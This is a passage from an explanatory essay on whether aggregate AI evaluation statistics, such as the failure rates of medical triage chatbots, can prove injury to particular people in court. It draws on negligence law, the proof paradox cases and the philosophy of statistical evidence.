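# Can aggregate statistical evaluations of an AI system prove harm to particular people?

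## What a failure rate says, and about whom

AI developers, academics and government institutes evaluate AI systems by running them on many test cases or by sampling their recorded outputs. They then calculate a failure rate, which is the share of outputs, in a stated set of uses, that fall short of some criterion. An evaluation might show, for instance, that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4% of conversations about urgent symptoms. Because one system can answer millions of people, even a low rate can mean many failures, and people may understandably conclude that the system has hurt people and that its maker should be held responsible.

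Courts, though, mostly decide what happened in particular events. Someone who sues over bad medical advice has to show what that advice did to them. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, describe a gap between scientists, who study groups, and trial courts, which have to decide single cases. They separate "framework" evidence, which states a general finding (benzene can cause leukaemia), from "diagnostic" evidence, which applies the finding to the case at hand (benzene caused this plaintiff's leukaemia). Judges sometimes let experts give diagnostic evidence and sometimes don't, and they rarely explain why. An AI evaluation is framework evidence, and the difficulty arises when someone tries to use it as diagnostic evidence.

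### Four claims

Public argument about AI harm tends to run together four different claims:

- The system fails at a certain rate.
- The system has injured someone.
- The system has injured about so many people.
- The system injured this person.

An evaluation directly measures only how often a system fails, and even a carefully measured failure rate can involve no victims. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 invented psychiatric cases, each written as a single message with everything needed to judge its urgency. In 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), the chatbot recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. No patients took part, so these failures injured nobody. The rate also depends on which cases count as emergencies. When the researchers counted only cases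 that at least three quarters of clinicians had rated as emergencies, the chatbots missed 35 of 430 (8.1%).

A failure rate also depends on which conversations are tested. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots over several turns. They recognised emergencies such as reduced fetal movements, then backed down when the simulated user minimised the symptoms without adding any new facts. A test built from single messages would miss this. In a Kenyan deployment, the chatbot at first kept to its assessment in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After revision, the versions built on ChatGPT and on the medical model MedGemma did so in all of them. So the claim "this chatbot fails 5% of the time" is incomplete without the version and the uses it covers.

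Turning a rate into a number of people takes a further step, usually multiplication. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team graded 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot, and the team infers that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice. That may well be right, but it depends on how closely the 222 questions resemble what patients really ask. It is also an estimate of unsafe answers and doesn't measure how many of them hurt anyone.

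### From wrong answers to injuries

In an invented example, a health chatbot answers 100,000 people with urgent symptoms. Without it, 2,000 of them (2%) would delay care and suffer lasting injury. With it, 3,000 (3%) do. The chatbot gives wrong advice in 4,000 of the conversations (4%). The example assumes that wrong answers fall at random, so people who would have delayed anyway are as likely to get one as anyone else. It also assumes that right answers change nothing and that all 1,000 extra injuries come from wrong answers.

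| | Injured because of the advice | Injured, but would have been anyway | Not injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 1,000 | 80 | 2,920 | 4,000 |
| Right answer | 0 | 1,920 | 94,080 | 96,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The 80 in the top row are the 2% of the wrongly advised who would have delayed care whatever the chatbot told them. Another 2,920 got wrong advice but came to no lasting harm. Perhaps they ignored it, or a relative drove them to hospital, or the symptoms passed. One wrong answer in four caused an injury, so the failure rate is 4% but the excess injury rate is 1 percentage point (3% minus 2%). Reporting the 4% as the share of users harmed overstates the damage fourfold, and blaming the chatbot for all 3,000 injuries overstates it threefold.

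Studies of human doctors suggest that there is no standard fraction, such as one in four, of diagnostic errors that cause harm. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021), experienced general practitioners reviewed 2,057 consultations at 21 English practices. They agreed on a possible, likely or certain missed diagnosis in 89 of them (4.3%), and rated 37% of the misses as causing moderate to severe avoidable harm. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients, with moderate or major harm to 35 of the 52, about two thirds. For American emergency departments, *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate of some diagnostic error in 5.7% of visits and serious preventable harm to 0.3% of patients, which is very roughly one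 in nineteen errors. Part of that spread comes from different definitions of harm, but part is surely real, since a missed diagnosis matters more in someone already sick enough to be in hospital.

Even a good measurement of errors among real patients may not show how many were injured. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI checking tool across 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that the errors didn't matter, because nearly everyone in both groups improved and a phone call is an imprecise way to detect injury. But nobody can infer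 the size of any drop in injuries from the drop in errors.

A failure rate also has to be compared with a baseline, which is how often the injury would occur without the system or without its fault. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on cases drawn from real requests by doctors for a specialist's advice. Depending on the system, the recommendations had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing had that potential in 37%, so even the worst system did better than no action by this measure. But that comparison is generous to the system if the patient would otherwise have seen a competent specialist.

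The two meanings of baseline, no system and no fault, can also give different results. They give the same result in the chatbot example only because right answers change nothing. Suppose instead that right answers rescued 500 of the people who would otherwise have delayed. Total injuries would fall to 2,500, only 500 more than without the chatbot, even though wrong answers had still injured at least 1,000 people. Similarly, a product could injure some people even if it did more good than harm overall.

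### Someone, but nobody in particular

An observer can be nearly certain that a system has injured someone even when the risk to each person is small. Leaving aside the one-in-four figure, if each of the 4,000 wrong answers had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring the person who read it, independently of the rest, the chance that all 4,000 people escaped injury would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 1.8%. An observer could then be about 98% confident that the chatbot had injured somebody, although any given reader would still have a 99.9% chance of having escaped injury.

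The full example gives much stronger grounds. If the baseline is 2% and injuries are independent of one another, the number of injuries would typically vary by chance by about 44 (the standard deviation, √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). An excess of 1,000 is more than twenty times that, so a defendant would have a better argument disputing the 2% baseline than attributing the excess to chance.

Suppose nobody knows what the chatbot told any of the 3,000 injured users. The chatbot injured 1,000 of them, so the chance that it injured any particular one is one in three (lawyers and epidemiologists call this the probability of causation). A court that asked in each case whether the chatbot had more likely than not caused the injury would answer no in all 3,000 cases and be wrong in 1,000 of them.

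These 1,000 people are *unidentifiable victims*, meaning that nobody can tell them apart, on any available evidence, from others who would have suffered the same injury anyway. An *unidentified victim*, by contrast, is someone whose name is not yet known but could be found from records. The English patients harmed by missed diagnoses were unidentified. The published study reports them only as a percentage, but the reviewers worked from their case notes, and the practices know whose notes those were. Radiation is the classic source of unidentifiable victims, since a cancer caused by fallout can look exactly like one that would have occurred anyway.

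Legal scholars call a claimant with this problem an "indeterminate plaintiff." *Two Steps Forward, No Looking Back*, an article on Canadian class actions, takes the term from John G. Fleming and uses it for a member of a group in which one wrongdoer injured only some people and no member can tell which. The article criticizes courts for turning most such claimants away because nobody can prove that the defendant caused each individual injury.

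How precisely an investigator can identify the chatbot's victims depends largely on what records its maker kept. If there are no logs and users can't remember the advice, the investigator can't tell the 1,000 people it harmed from the rest of the 3,000 injured. If the logs survive, the investigator can rule out the 1,920 injured people who received right answers and look only at the 1,080 who received wrong ones. Eighty of those would have delayed anyway, and no log can show which.

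### What a claimant has to prove

To succeed in negligence, the ordinary civil claim for careless injury, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the damage is of a kind the law compensates. For the chatbot, the claimant must show that its maker had a duty to take reasonable care for the people the chatbot advised, that the maker breached that duty (by skipping tests that a careful company would have run, say), that the breach led this claimant to delay medical care, and that the delay caused a lasting injury.

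Other routes to liability don't require proof of carelessness. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) describe the main ones in Europe in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*. Under product liability, the claimant must prove a defect instead of a breach. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Under strict liability, which the law attaches to certain dangerous things and activities, the claimant need only show that the risk in question materialised and caused the damage. Both routes still require the claimant to connect the defendant's product or activity to their own injury, and with AI that connection is often the hard part to prove. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that an expert may struggle to establish it even with the defendant's documentation, training data and logs.

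A failure rate is most useful for proving breach or defect. If the chatbot errs in 4% of conversations and a comparable one errs in 1%, the claimant has a decent argument that its maker could have built something safer. The argument is weaker against a professional who used the tool. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, worries that injured people will regularly lose such cases because the errors are statistical certainties inside the technology rather than the user's fault. A doctor who relies sensibly on a tool with a known error rate may have done nothing careless when it fails.

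The law of toxic exposure separates two questions about causation. *Differential Etiology*, an article on group data in court, explains that general causation is whether the exposure can cause such an injury in anyone, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's. Epidemiology is suited to the general question. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, describes it as the study of whether exposure in a population is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. The chatbot's 3% against 2% is the same kind of evidence. It supports the claim that bad advice from the chatbot can injure people, but each of the 3,000 must still prove that the advice caused their own injury.

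A civil claimant must usually prove every element of a claim on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Most people read this as more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and American law applies an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, to some civil allegations, including fraud in many states. A one-in-three chance meets none of these standards. A chance above one half might not be enough either, because courts distrust naked statistical evidence, which is a bare frequency with nothing to tie it to the person in question.

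All of this concerns private claimants, who sue over something that happened to them. To have standing to sue in American federal courts, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental organisations challenged rules for the national forests, and the Supreme Court held that generalised harm to the forests was not enough. The majority required such groups to show that "at least one identified member had suffered or would suffer harm", as quoted in a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship. It did not accept a high probability that some unnamed member would suffer harm.

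A regulator sues or issues orders on behalf of the public and need not have been injured itself. What it must prove depends on the statute, but often it need only show that a product is unsafe or that its maker's claims about it are false. Suppose the chatbot's maker had advertised that the chatbot gave wrong advice in fewer than 1% of urgent conversations. A sound measurement of 4% would contradict that claim, and the regulator could make its case without finding any of the 1,000 people the chatbot injured.

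## Why courts hesitate to decide a case on a bare statistic

Courts tend to reject a claim supported only by a statistic, even when the statistic makes the claim more likely true than not. Law teachers often introduce this puzzle with a road accident.

### The bus on Main Street

At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She swerved and hit a parked car. The bus didn't stop, and she could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair." She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run buses on that street. Its timetable listed a 12:45 departure from Winthrop Highlands for a half-hour trip, so one of its buses should have been on the route at the time.

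In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the trial judge's directed verdict for the company, which had ended the case without a decision by the jury. Private or chartered buses could also use the street, so the court called the ownership of the bus "a matter of conjecture." The mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favoured Smith, but that was not enough. The court borrowed two comparisons from an earlier decision. If coloured cars outnumber black ones among this year's models, that doesn't justify finding that a particular undescribed new car was coloured. Nor does the fact that only a minority of men die of cancer show that a particular man died of something else. On this view, the law requires the judge or jury to actually believe the claim because of the evidence, even if some doubt lingers.

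The case is weaker authority against statistics than its fame suggests. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson points out in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that Smith's evidence contained no numbers, so the judges were guessing the odds from a franchise and a timetable. Still, the cancer comparison suggests that they would also have resisted a much higher and better-measured probability.

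Some scholars still defend the test of actual belief. The legal scholar Richard Wright describes standards of proof under which no probability, however high, can replace a belief in the facts themselves. But the test doesn't explain why a jury that accepts a 90% chance that a claim is true shouldn't go on to believe it. In *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Ross reports a suggestion by Lara Buchak and Clayton Littlejohn that people may blame someone only if they believe that the person did wrong, and that a degree of confidence isn't enough. Sarah Moss replies that this fits criminal trials better than civil ones, where the standard is only which side is more likely to be right.

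Scholars have since invented simpler cases. In Laurence Tribe's blue bus case (1971), a bus injures someone, nobody can tell whose it was, and one company runs most of the buses on the route. Different authors give the company different shares, usually between 70% and 90%.

In L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case (1977), 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organiser sues one spectator and has no other evidence. The probability that this man did not pay is 50.1%, which is more likely than not, but the same is true of every other spectator. If the organiser can win this case, he can win against all 1,000 and collect from the 499 who paid.

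Charles Nesson moved the problem to a criminal court. Of 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 join in killing a guard, and no witness can say which one held back, so each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro compares convicting one of these prisoners with convicting someone on an eyewitness's testimony. The 4% risk of error is explicit in the prisoners' case, while nobody can put so exact a figure on the risk that the eyewitness is wrong. Shaviro doubts that this difference in explicitness matters much morally, but concedes that the feeling of a difference persists.

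### What mock jurors did with the same odds

The psychologist Gary Wells showed in 1992 that people can believe a defendant is probably responsible and still not find it liable. His mock jurors read about a colour-blind woman suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus had killed her dog. Only two companies, Blue and Grey, used the road. One group of jurors learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the bus traffic. Another group learned that a weighing-station attendant had logged a blue bus shortly before the accident, and that his log was wrong 20% of the time. Both groups put the chance that a Blue Bus was responsible at about 80%, but 8.2% of the traffic group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the attendant group.

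Wells also tested evidence from tyre tracks. In one version, an official found that the tracks matched 80% of Blue's buses and 20% of Grey's. In another, the official used a matching technique that was right 80% of the time, and said he believed that a blue bus had killed the dog. Jurors again gave similar probabilities in both versions, but tended to find against the company only in the second. Physical evidence from the scene did not usually persuade them if it only showed what share of each fleet matched.

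Wells thought that jurors were reasoning backwards from the event to the evidence. If the bus was really grey, the attendant's log was wrong, but the traffic figures would be right whatever colour the bus was. According to Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated the gap between verdicts based on the two kinds of evidence but rejected Wells's explanation. They also found that jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so a preference for human testimony didn't explain the gap. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hold back when they can easily imagine the other company's bus doing it, though how easily they said they could imagine this explained only part of their verdicts.

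Concern about fairness probably plays a part too. When Hal Arkes and two colleagues replicated the effect again in 2012, jurors who thought it unfair to blame the company without proof of its direct involvement were much more likely to find in its favour. These findings don't settle whether the jurors were right, but they do rule out the explanation that people reject statistics only because they misjudge probabilities.

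### A chatbot above one half

The health chatbot described earlier doesn't raise this puzzle, since each injured user had only one chance in three of being its victim. But suppose a worse version gives wrong advice in 12% of urgent conversations instead of 4%, and everything else stays the same. Of its 100,000 users, 5,000 now suffer lasting injury: 2,000 who would have delayed care anyway and 3,000 whom the advice delayed. With no record of what it told anyone, each injured user has a 60% chance of being one of the 3,000. (The risk is now more than double the baseline, a threshold with a history of its own in toxic tort cases.)

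Thomson's version of the bus case also uses the figure of sixty per cent. A taxi weaving across the road forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car. She can't see the taxi's colour, but six of the ten taxis in town that night belong to Red Cab. If a court should refuse to hold Red Cab liable, should it reject the chatbot users' claims for the same reason?

### A causal link

Thomson thinks that the missing ingredient is a causal connection between the evidence and the fact it is supposed to prove. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

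1. Jurors who find a defendant liable do more than state an opinion, because other people will act on what they say and make the defendant pay.
2. It is unjust to do that to someone if it is just luck that the verdict is true.
3. A high probability leaves the truth of the verdict to luck. Evidence with the right causal connection to the fact doesn't, because one guarantees the other.
4. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no causal connection with the accident.

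She supports the third step with a lottery example. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets, so he can be 95% confident that Bert will lose. But he doesn't know that Bert will lose. If he said "I know you'll lose" and got Bert to throw the tickets away, he would wrong Bert, even if none of them turned out to be the winner.

Evidence can have the right connection to an accident in several ways. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, its being red would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Lawyers call evidence with this kind of connection to the particular event *individualized*.

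On Thomson's account, statistics can be individualized evidence too. She imagines a job applicant who alleges racial discrimination and shows that the employer's workforce looks very different from the local population. The figures suggest that the employer intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain both the make-up of the workforce and the applicant's rejection. Thomson's account also helps explain Wells's tyre-track case. The tracks are causally connected with a bus that had certain tyres, but both companies own such buses, so only the number each company owns points to Blue.

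The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), objects that a jury may properly believe a witness who turns out to have lied, even though nothing about the taxi's colour caused that testimony. Thomson can answer that she asks jurors in a civil case only to think it more probable than not that they have a causal guarantee. But if a 51% chance of a guarantee is good enough, it's hard to see why a 60% chance of the fact itself isn't. Thomson admits that it is "a very hard question to answer" why individualized evidence should make people readier to impose liability.

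A chatbot's failure rate looks more like the hiring figures than the taxi count. A high rate suggests a fault in the system, such as a tendency to drop a warning when the user plays down the symptoms. That fault would explain both the failures in testing and the bad answer that a claimant says they received. Red Cab's market share, by contrast, does not explain how anyone drove. So on Thomson's account, the rate counts to some degree as individualized evidence that the chatbot misadvised this user, though the evidence is weak, since even the worse version gets 88% of conversations right. The rate does not help show that the advice delayed this user, because it has no causal connection with whatever separates a user whom the advice delayed from one who would have delayed anyway.

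### Sensitivity and incentives

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) ask what the court would have believed if the truth had been otherwise. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket lost would have believed the same about a winning ticket, but someone who checked the numbers in a newspaper would probably have noticed a win. This holds even if the chance of error is one in a million in both cases.

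The bus cases work the same way. If the bus had belonged to another company, a fairly reliable witness would probably not have said it was blue. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would still have held it liable.

They deny, however, that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children to live under. One system convicts only on evidence that supports knowledge, and the other is less respectable philosophically but convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they think, is a kind of fetishism. Relying on the statistic does seem more accurate. If Blue Bus runs 70% of the buses, a court that always holds it liable for accidents involving unidentified buses will be wrong in about 30% of cases, and a court that never does will be wrong in about 70%. Their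 later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, takes the charge of "knowledge fetishism" further.

Enoch and colleagues argue that courts should care about incentives, because the law deters people best when their chance of punishment depends on what they do. They imagine John outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the people inside are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, he faces conviction whether he pays or not, so he might as well climb the fence. Evidence that depends on his own conduct, such as a video of the fence, gives him a reason to pay. Incentives and sensitivity fit together in their theory because the fact that would deter John, that he won't be punished if he pays, also makes a verdict sensitive.

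Martin Smith objects to the first half because a court can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive. He imagines a riot in which people carry 100 televisions out of a shop and only one person has paid. The police stop Joe with one of the televisions. If he stole it on impulse, the evidence is sensitive, because otherwise he would have gone home without a television and there would be no evidence against him. But the evidence isn't sensitive if Joe is the one customer who paid, so the court would have to know whether he is guilty before it could apply the test.

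The incentive argument also has limits. Ross notes that a customer can ask for proof of purchase and a bus company can track its fleet by GPS, so both can obtain evidence to counter the statistics. Enoch and colleagues accept that their theory gives courts no reason to reject a statistic that doesn't damage incentives.

Chatbots may well be a case of that kind. The evidence is still insensitive for the individual user, since the failure rate would be 12% even if this user had received perfect advice. But the incentives favor relying on the rate, because the chatbot's maker can reduce it by fixing the chatbot, whereas Blue Bus can't reduce its market share by driving carefully. If courts refuse to accept the rate as evidence and no logs survive, the maker pays for none of the 3,000 injuries and has a reason not to keep logs. Because Enoch and colleagues base their legal conclusion on incentives,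 they would have trouble explaining why the users should lose. They could fairly object to the amount of compensation, since compensating all 5,000 would charge the maker for 2,000 injuries that would have happened anyway.

### Errors that call for an explanation

Martin Smith suggests that no court should find a defendant guilty or liable without what he calls *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support when, given that evidence, more explanation would be needed if the claim were false than if it were true. If a witness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, something must explain the error, such as the witness lying or hallucinating, or another company copying the logo. If the evidence is that Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses, and the bus was someone else's, no such explanation is needed, because one bus in ten belongs to someone else. This requirement can apply in addition to the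 usual threshold of probability.

Unlike sensitivity, normic support depends only on the evidence in front of the court. It may also account for *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), which people sometimes cite as a case won on a statistic. A Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Martin Smith replies that the logo itself supports the finding, because if a truck with a Hertz logo isn't Hertz's, there should be an explanation.

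The most serious worry about requiring normic support is that it excludes too much. Two people can share a DNA profile by chance, so a DNA match with no other evidence fails the requirement, as Martin Smith accepts. Ross reports that Marcello Di Bello extends the worry to fingerprints, where experts also know in advance how errors arise. Smith offers normic support mainly as an interpretation of what courts already do, and he doesn't claim to have shown why the law should care about it.

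His test separates two kinds of chatbot failure rate. If wrong answers are scattered at random through 12% of conversations, or even 90%, a right answer needs no special explanation. But suppose testers find that one version gives a dangerous dose every time anyone asks about a certain drug. If a user asked that version about that drug and got the right dose, something must have been different, perhaps an unusual wording or a silent update. The test results would therefore give normic support to the claim that a user who asked that version about the drug received a bad answer. It is doubtful that they could also support the claim about injury, because two users in a hundred delay care even without a chatbot's influence, and one more such delay would need no special explanation.

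### Possibilities left open

Other philosophers say that a bare statistic fails because it leaves open possibilities that a court must rule out. Ross describes two versions of this view. Georgi Gardiner holds that proving a claim means ruling out the alternatives that nobody can properly ignore, and that a stricter standard of proof requires ruling out more of them. One such alternative is that another company's bus caused the accident, and no market share rules that out. Moss holds that people can know probabilities as well as plain facts. She argues that the civil standard requires the court to *know* that the defendant is more than 50% likely to be liable, which it can't know without ruling out certain ways of being wrong.

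Deciding which alternatives matter is difficult. If the answer depends on how probable they are, a 30% chance that the witness is mistaken matters as much as a 30% chance that the bus belonged to another company. If it depends on something else, the theory needs to include that criterion. Otherwise, people who already distrust market shares will count whichever alternatives justify their distrust.

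The uncertainty matters less for the chatbot, because the remaining alternative is clearly a serious one. Of the 5,000 injured users, 2,000 would have delayed anyway. No sensible rule would let a court ignore the possibility that a claimant was one of them, and the failure rate does not rule it out in any one case.

Edward Cheng's theory reaches a similar result by arithmetic. As Ross presents it, a court should compare how probable the evidence would be on the claimant's story and on the defendant's, and find for the claimant if the ratio is above one. Blue Bus has the same market share on either story, so the ratio is exactly one and the claimant loses. The chatbot's 12% is also the same whether or not it injured this claimant. (A log that showed a wrong answer would be different, as it is much likelier on the claimant's story.)

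A rule like this can go badly wrong when it ignores how common each possibility is. Suppose 95% of a town's taxis are green and the rest are red, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was red. That testimony is four times as probable if the taxi was red, so the claimant wins under the rule. But in 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report four red taxis and wrongly report 19 green ones as red. The chance that the taxi was red is therefore only 4 in 23, or about 17%.

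### Which class does the claimant belong to?

The 60% figure is itself open to challenge, because everyone belongs to many groups at once, with different frequencies in each, and the statistics don't determine which group to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Thomson discusses a version of it in a footnote, responding to readers who had suggested that green cabs might have been more common in the part of town where the accident happened. She thinks the suggestion is mistaken, but offers to settle it by having Red Cab admit that the proportions were the same there.

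Real evidence seldom comes with such an admission, and the choice of group can decide the case. Suppose 20,000 of the chatbot's users play down their symptoms. The chatbot gives wrong advice to 44% of them and to 4% of the other 80,000, so the overall rate is still 12%. As before, a quarter of wrong answers cause an injury, and 2% of users would have delayed anyway.

| | Injured because of the advice | Injured, but would have been anyway | Chance that the advice was the cause |
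|---|---|---|---|
| Played down symptoms | 2,200 | 400 | 85% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 1,600 | 33% |
| All users | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% |

The 60% figure is correct for the users as a whole but a poor guide to either group. A court that relied on it would award damages to people in the second row who probably have no claim.

The table's assumption about who would have delayed care without the chatbot may also be false. People who play down their symptoms to a chatbot probably play them down to everyone, so more of them would have delayed anyway. If they make up 1,600 of the 2,000 people who would have delayed anyway, their figure drops from 85% to 58% and everyone else's rises from 33% to 67%. Everyone else then has the stronger claims, even though the chatbot's failure rates are the same.

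Enoch and colleagues leave the reference class problem aside because it affects witnesses as well. That seems fair, since a witness who is 70% reliable overall may be much worse at night or in rain. With software, though, investigators can address part of the problem. If they have the right version of a chatbot, they can test it on thousands of new conversations and measure its failure rate for ever narrower groups, whereas nobody can re-run the traffic in Winthrop in 1941. *SIM-UT* did something like this when it tested users who minimised their symptoms, although with only nine scenarios for the Kenyan deployment. Testing the chatbot cannot show how many people in each group would have delayed anyway, because that depends on the people and not on the software.

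### "All evidence is statistical"

Some scholars think courts should stop hesitating. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in a Florida law review, argues that statistics alone should be enough to decide a civil case, and even to convict in a criminal one. Ross cites Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan as qualified defenders of "legal probabilism," the view that standards of proof are probability thresholds.

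The best-known argument for deciding a case on a bare statistic is that all factual evidence is ultimately statistical, which even Tribe, who invented the blue bus case, accepted. A witness who is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time, just as 30% of the buses aren't Blue's.

If a court can convict someone on the odds of a DNA match, it can't have a general rule against statistics. Ross describes a case in which police find an attacker's DNA, search a database, and match it to someone whom nothing else connects to the crime. A forensic scientist puts the chance that the DNA isn't this person's at one in ten million. According to Martin Smith, American courts have convicted people on little more than such a match, though other defendants have won acquittals or appeals.

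The rival theories treat DNA matches differently. Enoch and Fisher argue in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (2015) that a match can pass the test that market share fails. If the suspect hadn't been the attacker, his DNA most probably wouldn't have been at the scene and the search wouldn't have produced his name. Martin Smith thinks a match on its own is probably a bare statistic, but he warns against treating evidence as statistical just because an expert can attach a number to it, as when a witness has a published error rate. Thomson is willing to grant that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since people learn about causes from statistics, but she still sees a difference between using statistics to show that a witness's eyes are reliable and using them in place of a witness.

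The probabilists seem right that the risk of error alone can't explain the hesitation, since courts routinely accept witness testimony that carries a greater risk. But a statistic and a witness can carry the same risk and still serve different functions in a trial. For example, a lawyer can cross-examine a witness about the particular bus in the case, but can question a statistician only about buses in general.

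Anyone who relies on probabilities also has to calculate the right one. Thomson gives the example of a witness who sees a killer with a combination of four unusual features that only one man in ten million has. The defendant, Mullins, has all four. If there are a billion men in the world, about 100 of them fit the description, so on this evidence alone the chance that Mullins is the killer is about 1%, even though the match may seem to make his guilt almost certain.

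A claimant's lawyer might make the same mistake with the chatbot, arguing that because only 2% of users would have suffered the injury without it, there is a 98% chance that it caused the claimant's injury. The correct figure for the worse version is 60%, because the chance depends on the share of *injured* users, not of all users, who would have been injured anyway.

### When the maker is known and the victim isn't

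In the bus cases, the court knows that someone wronged the claimant but doesn't know who. The chatbot's maker is known, but the court doesn't know whether this claimant received a wrong answer or whether that answer caused the injury. Because of this difference, some of the objections to bare statistics are much weaker in the chatbot case.

Courts hesitate partly because they fear punishing the blameless. If the taxi in Mrs. Smith's lane that night wasn't Red Cab's, Red Cab did nothing wrong. But the chatbot's maker did injure 3,000 people. Assuming the plaintiffs can also show that it was careless or that its product was defective, the only doubt is which people it injured. The maker is more like Tice in another of Thomson's examples. Tice fires 95 pellets at a man, someone else independently fires five, and a single pellet kills him. Tice is plainly guilty of attempted murder, but Thomson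 still thinks it would be wrong to convict him of murder on a 95% chance, because his guilt for the attempt doesn't prove that he killed the man. Her point also applies to the chatbot's maker, though less is at stake because the maker faces damages rather than a murder conviction.

Another reason is concern for the defendant's autonomy. David Wasserman, as Ross quotes him, thinks that a bare statistic ignores "the defendant's capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past." It is insulting to tell a paying spectator that he must be a gatecrasher because the people around him are. A company can hardly make the same complaint about a statistic describing its own product, because if the evaluation tested the right version, the failures it counted came from that product.

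In this case, the incentive argument mostly favours relying on the statistic, but the objections about the individual claimant remain. The rate would be the same whether or not the chatbot injured this person, and it leaves open the serious possibility that they would have delayed anyway. The problem in Cohen's rodeo, where an organiser who can sue on the odds collects from 499 people who paid, also arises here, but with many claimants instead of many defendants. If all 5,000 injured users can sue on the odds, 2,000 of them collect for injuries that the chatbot didn't cause. A court that let them all win would know in advance that it was making 2,000 mistakes, even if it couldn't identify any of them. Courts have sometimes accepted such errors when the alternative was to turn every victim away, notably in claims over asbestos and over drugs made by several manufacturers.

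None of these objections should stop a court from deciding a claim about the rate itself. In the bus case, the statistic is used as evidence of who owned one bus. But if a regulator accuses the chatbot's maker of falsely advertising an error rate below 1% in urgent conversations, the rate is the fact in dispute. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 such conversations contains 40 wrong answers. If the true rate were 1%, we would expect about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3 (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). Forty is more than nine standard deviations above that expected number.

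Unlike market share, this evidence has the causal link Thomson requires, because the chatbot's real failure rate helped to cause the 40 wrong answers. It is also sensitive, because a chatbot that met its advertised rate would almost certainly have given far fewer. A competent evaluator can check the remaining alternatives, such as a biased sample or careless grading. Even the reference class problem mostly disappears, because the advertisement specifies which conversations it covers, although the parties may still argue over what counts as "urgent."

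Martin Smith's theory is the hardest to reconcile with sampling. Read strictly, it implies that no random sample could prove a rate, because a sample can be very unrepresentative by chance, just as a lottery ticket can win, and neither needs a special explanation. But this would also rule out proof by sampling in every other field, which seems a better reason to doubt the strict reading than to doubt sampling. Investigators can avoid the problem by grading all the recorded conversations instead of a sample.

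An estimate that the chatbot injured about 3,000 people is also a claim about a group. It needs more evidence than the failure rate does, because it depends on how many users would have delayed care anyway. But a court or regulator that is satisfied with the evidence for that number can accept the estimate without ruling for any particular person among the 5,000.

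## From excess risk in a group to the cause of one injury

Courts have decades of practice with injuries that could have several causes, mostly from claims over drugs, chemicals and asbestos, which lawyers call toxic torts. A factory worker with lung cancer may have breathed in something at work, but he may also have smoked, and some people get lung cancer without doing either.

### From a study to a verdict

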